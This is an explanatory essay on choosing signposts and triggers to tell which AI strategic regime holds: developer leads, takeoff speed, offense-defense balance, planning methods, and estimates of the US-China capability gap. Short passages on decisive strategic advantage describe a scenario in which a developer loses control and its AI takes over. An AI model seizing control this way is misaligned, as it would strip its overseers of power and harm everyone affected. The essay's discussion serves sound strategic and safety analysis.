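# Signposts that show which AI strategic regime the world is in

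## What a strategic regime is and what a signpost does

AI strategy is the study of what governments, AI companies and others should do so that the arrival of very capable AI goes well. Much of its advice conflicts. Some writers want one government to build the most powerful systems first and in secret, while others want many companies and countries to move slowly and in the open. Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it comes from different guesses about facts that nobody can yet settle: how far ahead the leading developer will be, how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level, and whether it will help attackers or defenders more. A strategic regime is a combination of answers to those questions that makes some strategies sensible and others dangerous. Since nobody knows in advance which regime the world will be in, some planners propose to watch signposts, which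 are quantities that give evidence of the regime, and to change strategy when that evidence arrives.

### Lead, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance

The lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually given in months. In AI the leaders are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. The American lead on the atomic bomb was four years. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) points out that the Soviet Union took that long to make its own bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Leads in AI are shorter, and the NonZero Newsletter puts the American lead over China at an estimated seven months.

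A lead is useful because it gives the leader time for something other than racing. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) by how much time each would have. International cooperation might provide ten years for safety work and the US government one to three, while a leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months.

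Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, defines a slow takeoff as one where capabilities improve gradually over months or years. Its example of gradual improvement is the progress between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4, which brought large gains through several years of incremental work. In a fast takeoff, a gain of that size might take weeks.

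The offense–defense balance is whether a given level of AI capability and spending helps attackers or defenders more. Biology is the field where people usually worry that attackers have the advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, so they doubt "defensive acceleration", a proposal to stay ahead of misuse by investing heavily in protective technology. Software could favor either side, because a model that finds a flaw in a program helps both intruders exploit it and maintainers repair it.

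### Why the combination matters

A single project with a long lead in a fast takeoff may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take over the world. Such a project could determine the outcome with one act. In Kokotajlo's hopeful example, the developer keeps its AI under control, refrains from taking over, and helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects to build human-level AI. In the corresponding bad case, the developer does not control its AI, and the AI takes over. In both cases, no rival is close enough to act as a check, and there is little time to correct a mistake.

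The length of a lead and the speed of AI progress multiply each other. Kokotajlo argues from military history that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the rest; the best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI progress runs *k* times as fast as industrial progress did, a lead of *L* years is equivalent to about *k* × *L* industrial years. A thirty-year industrial lead is therefore equivalent to an AI lead of three years at *k* = 10, or less than four months at *k* = 100.

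This arithmetic works only if the lead stays the same length in calendar time while everything speeds up. It might, because in Kokotajlo's model every project can use published innovations but the leader also has the largest hoard of private ones, so it can pull away without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. But a fixed stock of secrets gives a lead of fewer months when rivals invent faster. Secrets also leak, as England found when it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the essay's key arguments was "importantly flawed", and revised the overall view.

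In a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Nick Bostrom's book, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. But Christiano doubted that change would be so abrupt, and saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if it wasn't. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and governments would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it.

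In the opposite regime, leads are short, AI improves gradually and defenders keep up with each new capability. No single act can decide the outcome, and none is needed, because slower work by many actors can succeed. Companies can repair faults as they appear, legislators can learn from small accidents, and rivals can copy each other's safety methods along with their products. A secret crash programme would be a mistake here, because it would alarm rivals and gain only an advantage that they would soon erase. Relying on slow work would be just as mistaken if one project were far ahead in a fast takeoff, because institutions would still be drafting their rules when the time to apply them had passed.

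Changing one variable can undermine a strategy. Suppose leads stay short and progress stays gradual, but AI helps attackers more than defenders. The spread of capability that kept any one actor from dominating then also equips many people who might do harm, so slow work by many actors no longer looks safe.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman drew up a grid of this kind for the US government in their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems in government. They ask whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or plateau for a long time as "bounded and jagged" intelligence, strong in some fields and weak in others. They also ask whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard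 to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate. Two possible answers to each of the three questions give eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | The American situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Alone at the top, with room to slow down |
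| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period alone at the top |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

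In World One, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a second Manhattan Project, possibly with expanded use of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It would tighten chip export controls as far as it could enforce them and harden data centers and model weights against theft. It might also seek an agreement with Beijing on mutual restraint, though a fragile one. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from getting there.

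The advice for World Seven is nearly the opposite. Secrecy achieves little when rivals can copy whatever they see, so it may be better to release safe versions of key systems openly or license them widely. Export controls help less and in extreme cases may do harm. The government would focus on financing data centers and networks abroad, so that other countries build on American systems before Chinese ones reach them.

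China races in both worlds, so the reversal comes from the other two answers. Comparing neighbouring worlds helps to separate their effects. The value of export controls depends mostly on how hard copying is. They remain valuable in World Five, where AI plateaus but catching up is hard, and lose much of their force in World Three, where superintelligence is possible but catching up is easy. A Manhattan-style mobilization makes sense only if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. If China is not racing (World Two), Sullivan and Feldman think mobilization is probably unnecessary. If copying is easy (World Three), a single national champion adds little security, because rivals soon have whatever it builds. If AI plateaus (World Five), research spending can stay below emergency levels.

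These axes only partly match the variables of a strategic regime. AI progress is close to takeoff speed, although Sullivan and Feldman focus more on where progress ends up than on how quickly it gets there. Ease of catching up determines how long a lead lasts. China's intent has no counterpart among those variables, and it is hard to monitor because they think Beijing might switch to racing overnight and allow that it might race in secret.

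The axes do not include offense–defense balance. Defense appears only in the advice, especially for World Three, where the country is urged to prepare its cyber, biological and infrastructure defenses for AI-enabled attacks. Whether any affordable amount of preparation would be enough depends on the offense–defense balance. World Three therefore combines two different worlds, and resilience is a sound strategy only in the one where affordable preparation is enough.

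Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour a global halt to dangerous AI development. They compare this halt with three scenarios they consider reckless: a US national project to build superintelligence, light-touch oversight of private companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI. The halt requires political will and a means of enforcement. The national project requires a substantial lead and control over what it builds. Light-touch oversight can last only until private AI has major effects on national security. The standoff requires states to be able to monitor rival projects and disrupt them in time.

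### Signposts and triggers

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan around the most likely world, hedge against the worst ones and revise the odds as evidence comes in, with intelligence agencies tracking the signals. This kind of planning predates the debate about AI. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out a version developed at the research organization RAND for the US Army, which had just lost the assumptions it relied on during the Cold War. The method identifies which assumptions under an existing plan could fail within the planning period. It defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption".

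A clear example of a signpost comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The case for building it assumed that gas prices would hold. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped an informal agreement that capped the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets at 35 percent, and they might drop it if relations with Moscow thawed. Shell's planners therefore worked out what a thaw would look like and who might lead it, and Mikhail Gorbachev was on their list. Other assumptions have no signpost this clear. Participants in a workshop for the Army imagined the United Nations taking over as the world's main peacekeeper, but could not find any single incident that would reliably mark the change.

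Planners use triggers to link signposts to actions, because a signpost alone does not settle what anyone should do. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Walker and colleagues (2001). Triggers are "critical values of signpost variables beyond which additional pre-specified actions should be implemented". Preparing those actions in advance is a large part of the idea. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2014) has planners complete the studies, engineering design, and political and financial groundwork for each response, then keep the results until the signpost variable reaches its trigger value.

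Dewar and colleagues let a signpost be a threshold itself, so signposts and triggers overlap in their work, but it is more useful to keep them separate. Suppose a company plans to use its lead for safety research and needs at least two months to do it. The signpost is the size of the lead, which the company can estimate every month. The trigger is a lead of less than two months, at which point the company switches to another plan it has already prepared. People can agree about the measurement and still disagree about the trigger, because the trigger also depends on how harmful it would be to act too early or too late.

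### Four indicators

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only as a service.

Many quantities could serve as signposts, though some distinguish regimes much better than others. Four bear directly on the regime variables. Gaps between frontier developers, which analysts estimate from benchmark scores and release dates, show how large the lead is. Research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it, and it bears on takeoff speed because AI helping to build better AI is one way a fast takeoff could begin. Diffusion lag is the time between a capability's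 first appearance in a closed frontier model and in an open-weight one, and it shows how long a lead keeps others from having that capability. Trends in cyber offense and defense bear on the offense–defense balance, and cyberattacks are frequent enough to count.

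## Choosing indicators that can tell the regimes apart

The choice of indicators starts with a plan, because a measure such as the gap between developers or the number of cyberattacks is a signpost only if someone's plan depends on it. The planner writes the plan down, identifies the assumptions that would make it fail if they were false, works out what early signs would show that each one is failing, and only then chooses what to measure. Starting from the available data tends to produce a long list of interesting numbers that nobody would act on.

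### From a plan to a signpost

Dewar and colleagues break assumption-based planning into five steps. Suppose, for example, that a government expects its leading AI company to stay a year ahead of any foreign rival. Once the company has a model with dangerous capabilities, the government plans to spend that year testing the model, fixing its faults and negotiating with the rival.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. This plan needs a lead of at least twelve months. It also assumes that the rival's public models are about as good as its secret ones, that nobody steals the company's weights, that export controls keep limiting the rival's chips, and that the company will agree to wait. Planners rarely write down all their assumptions. In 1987, an assumption-based review of a proposed US military doctrine revealed an unstated belief that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated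 long-range weapons. The discovery led to changes in the doctrine, even though the lead later became more secure. A plan can also create new assumptions. A government that holds its own company back for a year assumes that the rival won't speed up when it hears about the pause.

In the second step, the planner keeps only the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them false). The company's plan depends heavily on its data centers continuing to run, but that assumption is fairly safe. The plan also depends heavily on the weights staying secret, and that assumption is vulnerable because one theft could suddenly end the company's lead.

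The third step is to find signposts for the assumptions that remain. For this plan they might look like this:

| Assumption | What people would see early if it were failing | Quantity to track |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is at least twelve months | The rival matches each new capability sooner | Months between the leader's result and the rival's on the same test |
| The rival has no much better secret model | The rival buys far more chips than its public models need | Estimated computing power owned, less estimated use |
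| The weights stay secret | Hired testers get deep into the company's network | Share of test intrusions that reach the weights |
| Export controls limit the rival's chips | Smuggling grows | Estimated advanced chips reaching the rival each quarter |

The last two steps are to identify shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, a dinner date depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's is hedging. Here the government could shape events by paying for better security around the weights, and hedge by preparing a shorter testing programme that fits into three months. If the plan were American and the rival Chinese, the hedge would already be needed, because the NonZero Newsletter's estimate of that lead is seven months.

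### Five questions to ask of a signpost

A quantity can track the right assumption and still make a poor signpost. Raso and colleagues judge each signpost by its relevance and observability. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) look for signposts that are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to the people who must act, and connected to the institutions that decide. They adapted these criteria from research on the role of knowledge in policy and illustrated them with the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. For AI strategy, four questions cover most of the criteria in both papers, but a fifth is needed that neither paper includes.

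Does the quantity discriminate between regimes? This is what Raso and colleagues mean by relevance: how closely a quantity tracks the uncertainty that matters. Observability is how well the available data reveal the quantity. They multiply the two:

informativeness = relevance × observability

If either factor is zero, the signpost is useless, and in practice raising one often lowers the other. Flood planners care most about the once-in-a-century flood, but it is so rare that records would take too long to show a change, so they watch something more common, such as the average yearly peak. For AI takeoff speed, the most relevant observation might be a company whose AI runs its research without people, but by the time outsiders could see that clearly, it might be too late to use the information.

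An indicator has to change early enough to leave time for a response. Haasnoot and colleagues find the last moment to decide by starting from the point when a plan stops working and subtracting the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the response. The signal has to come before then. Quantities near the start of a chain of causes usually change first. The Delta Programme tracks global sea level as well as levels on the Dutch coast because the global figure has less noise and should show a change sooner. Flood damage shows up later and has many causes, but officials find it more convincing. Chip purchases and damage from AI-enabled attacks probably differ in the same way, with purchases changing earlier and damage being more convincing.

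Indicators should be judged partly on how noisy they are. Raso and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which systematic error reduces, from precision, which random scatter reduces. They tested two signposts on the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger, by supposing that planners had started monitoring in 1985 and using real records up to 2013. The city's levees could hold a flow of 2,000 cubic metres per second, and the plan was to raise them if larger floods came more often than once in 25 years.

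One signpost was the average yearly peak flow over the previous 15 years, which began rising in 1997 and passed its highest trigger value in 2012. The other was the largest peak in the previous 25 years, which stayed below its lowest trigger value until 2010 and clearly exceeded the trigger in 2012. The average gave some early warning, which the maximum later confirmed. But the average barely responds when floods become more variable, so a city that watched only the average could miss an increase in danger.

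A good indicator is also hard for interested parties to distort. Neither paper considers this, probably because few people gain by falsifying river-flow data. AI companies have more reason to distort their figures. A company might overstate its research speed-up to investors and understate it to a regulator, or train a model on questions much like those in a benchmark. If reaching a published trigger would bring restrictions, a company has a motive to stay just below it. Quantities that are hard to fake, such as a data center's electricity use, are safer indicators, even when they reveal less about what the models can do.

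A signpost can pass its trigger without anyone responding unless someone is assigned to check it on a set date. The Delta Programme appointed a Signal Group of ten experts, and its list of signposts names who has to monitor each one. Even so, some of the people consulted saw little need for the system, since the programme already updated its plans every six years.

Raso and colleagues also judge the signposts as a set, which should cover every uncertainty that could make the plan fail and otherwise be as small as possible. Two assumptions can share a signpost if the response would be the same whichever one failed. For example, a rival might catch up through theft or through its own research. If the government would shorten its testing programme either way, it only needs to track the size of the gap. If theft would call for a different response, it needs its own signpost. Signposts that move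 together add little information and can make a conclusion seem better confirmed than it is.

### How far a signal should move a forecast

Planners can use Bayes' rule to measure how well a signal distinguishes between regimes. Suppose a planner gives a fast takeoff a 30 percent probability and a slow one 70 percent. The planner chooses a signal, such as the AI research speed-up doubling within a year at several companies, and judges that it has a 60 percent chance of appearing in a fast takeoff and a 20 percent chance in a slow one.

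Of 100 hypothetical worlds, 30 have a fast takeoff and 70 have a slow one. The signal appears in 18 of the fast worlds and 14 of the slow ones. If the planner sees the signal, the real world is like one of those 32, so the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 30 percent to 18/32, or 56 percent. Multiplying the prior odds of 3:7 by the likelihood ratio, 0.6/0.2 = 3, gives the same answer as odds of 9:7.

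If the planner looks and the signal is absent, 12 fast worlds and 56 slow ones remain, so the probability of a fast world falls to 18 percent. Planners can therefore learn from years when the signal is absent, provided that somebody looked for it.

A signal with a probability of 0.9 in both regimes appears in 27 of the fast worlds and 63 of the slow ones. Seeing it leaves the probability of a fast world at 27/90, or 30 percent, which was the planner's starting estimate. Because its likelihood ratio is 1, the signal should not change anyone's mind about takeoff speed, even if it is a historic achievement. People are easily misled by such signals, because a dramatic event feels like evidence for whichever regime they already associate with drama.

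Distortion weakens a signal in the same way. Suppose companies can convincingly fake the original signal in half of the cases where it is absent. The planner would then see a real or faked signal in 24 fast worlds and 42 slow ones, and the probability of a fast world would rise only to 36 percent.

This method's weak point is that someone has to estimate the likelihoods. A second planner might agree about everything except the chance of seeing the signal in a slow takeoff, putting it at 0.5 instead of 0.2. The same observation would then raise that planner's estimate from 30 percent to only 34 percent. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, found that new data may not settle the dispute over automated AI research. Writing down the likelihoods beforehand at least shows where people disagree and stops them from adjusting their estimates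 to fit the news.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has monitored its flood risk in this way since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against high storm tides, works with walls and embankments along the estuary. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on the ten indicators in the estuary's flood plan, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, and the number of people and properties at risk. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten.

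Some indicators have numerical limits. Closures should not exceed an average of 50 a year, because each one leaves less time for maintenance and for ships to pass. At least 98 percent of the fixed defences should be in their required condition. That share fell from 98.6 percent at the five-year review to 97.5 percent by 2021, which suggested that the defences were wearing out faster than expected. The plan also fixes how high the defences must eventually be, and when projections change, the agency changes the deadlines rather than the heights.

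Some indicators were hard to interpret. The agency found that 93 percent of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it could not tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variation. The number of closures each year was even noisier. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but more than ten times in only two other years since it opened. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase in closures.

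The first full revision changed several dates. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, defences upstream of the barrier now need upgrading by 2050 instead of 2065. The agency kept 2070 as the date for a replacement or upgraded barrier, but moved the decision on which option to build from 2050 to 2040. It kept all the options open because it had found that their costs and benefits were closer than it had thought.

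In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than anticipated. The 2023 timetable allows thirty years between the decision to build and a working barrier. On that schedule, a barrier needed in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed in 2050 required a decision by 2020, a year before the review that found no significant trend in closures. The agency may be able to build faster than that, but its well-run monitoring, with ten indicators and regular reviews, may still have given its warning late.

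The power to act is uneven too. The Environment Agency inspects more than 3,000 fixed defences but is responsible for maintaining only 12 percent of them. In London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected defence and charge the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* records that the plan's advisory group wrote to the environment secretary asking for legal force in spatial planning and long-term funding.

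### Where to set the trigger

A trigger gives false alarms if it is easy to reach and late alarms if it is hard to reach. The easy trigger is a low number for a quantity that rises with danger, such as research speed-up, and a high number for a quantity that shrinks as danger grows, such as a lead.

The government with the one-year plan might be able to estimate its lead only to within two months. If it abandons the plan whenever the estimate drops below twelve months, it will sometimes do so when the true lead is thirteen months and the plan is still sound. If it waits for an estimate below nine, the true lead can shrink to eleven months, too short for the plan, without the government acting.

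The government also needs time to respond. If the lead shrinks by half a month every month and changing plans takes four months, the government loses two more months of lead while it changes. To finish with a lead of twelve months, it would have to start when the true lead is fourteen. To be sure of starting by then despite the error in its estimates, it would have to act when the estimated lead falls to sixteen months, which would cause more false alarms.

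How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of acting when takeoff turns out to be slow, *M* the cost of failing to act when it turns out to be fast, and *p* the probability of a fast takeoff. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a fast takeoff is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 20 percent, and a planner who starts at 30 percent should act without waiting for any signal. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 75 percent, and the 56 percent in the earlier example isn't enough. An emergency national AI project may fall into the second case, because it could start an AI race that wouldn't otherwise happen.

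One way to soften the trade-off is to take cheap actions on weak signals and reserve expensive ones for strong signals. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading a trend by its p-value, the chance of seeing a trend at least that large if nothing had really changed. They would call a trend strong below 5 percent, moderate from 5 to 15, and weak up to about 25. A weak signal can justify research and preparation, while a dike that will stand for decades usually needs a strong one. When the Delta Programme saw early signs that sea level might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research but did not change its construction schedule. Haasnoot and colleagues make an exception for works that take 20 or 30 years to complete, because waiting for a strong signal may be too risky.

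Better measurement reduces both kinds of error. Thames Barrier operators sometimes close the gates as a precaution when they are unsure how high the tide will be, and those closures count toward the limit of 50. The plan therefore assumes that by 2040 tide forecasts will be accurate to within 0.2 metres. If they aren't, walls upstream may have to go up sooner.

### Newman's two paths to AGI

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) applies to AI the idea of writing down indicators in advance. Newman defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity, including any new jobs. The essay describes the slowest and fastest paths Newman finds plausible, then looks for differences between them that the public could see.

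On the slow path, models keep improving at self-contained tasks with clear right answers, but struggle with messy work and with problems that take people more than a few hours. AI makes AI researchers about twice as fast, and by 2035 it has changed the economy but not radically. On the fast path, AI-generated training data and AI-run experiments speed up progress, agents become widely useful in 2026, and AGI arrives soon after 2028 at the earliest. Newman thought the most important difference was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it.

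The public indicators include:

- reasoning models that improve steadily and become useful beyond mathematics, science and programming
- agents that work coherently for several hours on open-ended tasks and resist attempts to trick them
- adoption by people who are not enthusiasts
- a larger model that is better in many ways at once, preferably before the end of 2025
- spending on data centers that keeps growing geometrically
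- at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models

On the fast path Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

By December 2026, the easiest indicators to count mostly pointed to fast progress. Data-center spending was still climbing steeply. Agents could complete programming jobs that take a skilled person a full working day. AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a slow path on which tasks longer than a few hours remain especially difficult.

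Other indicators resolved only in part. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 to the public in April 2025, but Newman's condition was that it should consistently impress people, and users can argue about that indefinitely. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, came out before the deadline, in February 2025, but whether it was a broad enough advance depends on who makes the comparison. Resistance to trickery and the yearly breakthrough have the same problem, because Newman gave no number for them and named no judge.

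The clear results also distinguish the paths less well than they first appear to. Newman's slow path includes increasingly impressive benchmark results on tasks with checkable answers, so a new record on such a test is likely on both paths. Performance on messy work separates the paths much better, but it is harder to score. Slow adoption is also weak evidence, since Newman allows that regulation and habit could hold back the wider economy while AI development advances rapidly.

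A stricter version of the list would give each entry a test, a date and a judge. For example, the test for agents could be whether, by the end of 2026, an agent completes at least half of 50 office projects that each take a professional eight hours. A panel of managers would grade the work without knowing who did it. The entry would also give the probability of that result on the fast path and on the slow path. If the two probabilities were nearly equal, the author could drop the entry before anyone spent money measuring it.

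## Measuring how far ahead the leading developers are

To express a lead in months, an analyst has to put models on a common scale of capability and then convert the distance between them into time. Both steps involve choices that affect the estimate. For one Chinese model released in July 2026, published estimates of the gap to the American frontier range from a couple of weeks to more than five months.

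### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't separate models when it is so hard that they all fail or so easy that the best ones answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistics behind it. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

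score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

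The method can compare models that never took the same test. If an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test, the old and new models can be compared through the middling one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. A ten-point step is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

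Epoch AI calculates an error bar for each score by recomputing the index on 500 random resamplings of its data, which shows how much the results depend on which data are included. On 1 September 2026 the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1, was well inside that interval, so the index could not reliably show which model was better.

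The error bars widen when AI models score near the maximum on the tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In it, a score of 50 percent on the top tier determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95 percent determines it only to within 4 points.

Resampling can't reveal a fault that runs through all the data, so the error bars leave out some errors. Epoch AI has some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than makers of closed models do, which would make the gap between them look smaller than it is. A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while Google's models did the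 opposite. Old scores also change, because Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, went from 144.6 in an early table to 146.5 in September 2026. Anyone who sets a trigger in ECI points should record which edition of the index it refers to.

### Two ways to turn points into months

One way to convert a gap is to look back to the date when the leader first reached the follower's present score. The other is to divide the gap by the leader's current rate of progress. If the leader has always improved steadily, the answers match. If it has recently sped up or slowed down, they can be far apart, as these invented scores show:

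| | Leader 12 months ago | Leader 6 months ago | Leader now | Follower now | Looking back | Dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader speeds up | 100 | 102 | 114 | 101 | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| Leader slows down | 100 | 112 | 114 | 106 | 9 months | 24 months |

In the top row, the leader was at 101 nine months ago. It now gains 2 points a month, so its 13-point gap equals six and a half months of progress at its current rate. In the bottom row, the leader was at 106 nine months ago, but it now gains only a third of a point a month and would need two years to open an 8-point gap again.

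Looking back to when the leader first reached the follower's present score shows how long the leader has had those abilities to itself. Dividing the gap in scores by the leader's current rate of progress shows how much work at its current pace the gap represents. The two methods also give different results on real data. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by four months on average and by 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months.

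A leader considering a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That depends on the follower's speed, so dividing the capability gap by the leader's rate of progress gives the right answer only if the two move equally fast. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that the best Chinese model matched the US frontier of about five months earlier, but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Uncertainty in the Chinese trend alone gave a range for that gap from under nine months to over fourteen. A government that wants a year to test a dangerous model needs the forward-looking figure, even though it rests on a forecast.

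### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI has tracked the gap between Chinese and American models. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and counted how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

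That study stops around the end of 2025, but the same rule can be applied to the scores of September 2026. On 15 July the best Chinese score was 153.6, for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. American models had passed that level in December, so the gap was seven months. The next day the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. American models had passed that level on 5 March, so the gap fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, so the gap had grown to six months.

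A trigger based on a single day's reading would therefore go off whenever a rival released a model. An average over several months is steadier but reacts later. Measurement error adds further uncertainty. Even if every American score is exactly right, the uncertainty interval for Kimi K3's score corresponds to a gap of between 2.8 and 5.3 months on its release date.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a statistical model from the same family as Epoch AI's, but fitted it to individual questions rather than to whole-benchmark scores. It gave equal weight to five fields, from mathematics to cybersecurity, and ran the tests itself under controlled budgets. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that are not public.

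| Chinese model | Who measured | Similar American models | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch AI's scores | Just below GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |
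| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's scores | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The choice of tests explains most of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month gap and CAISI's estimate of eight months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, close to GPT-5.5, but scores that near the maximum leave little room to show differences between models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Similarly, the Beijing company Z.ai placed its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

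CAISI and Epoch AI report different gaps, but both place DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier, in August 2025. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, so it measures the gap from October, when OpenAI released the slightly better GPT-5 Pro. That rule alone shortens the gap to six and a half months.

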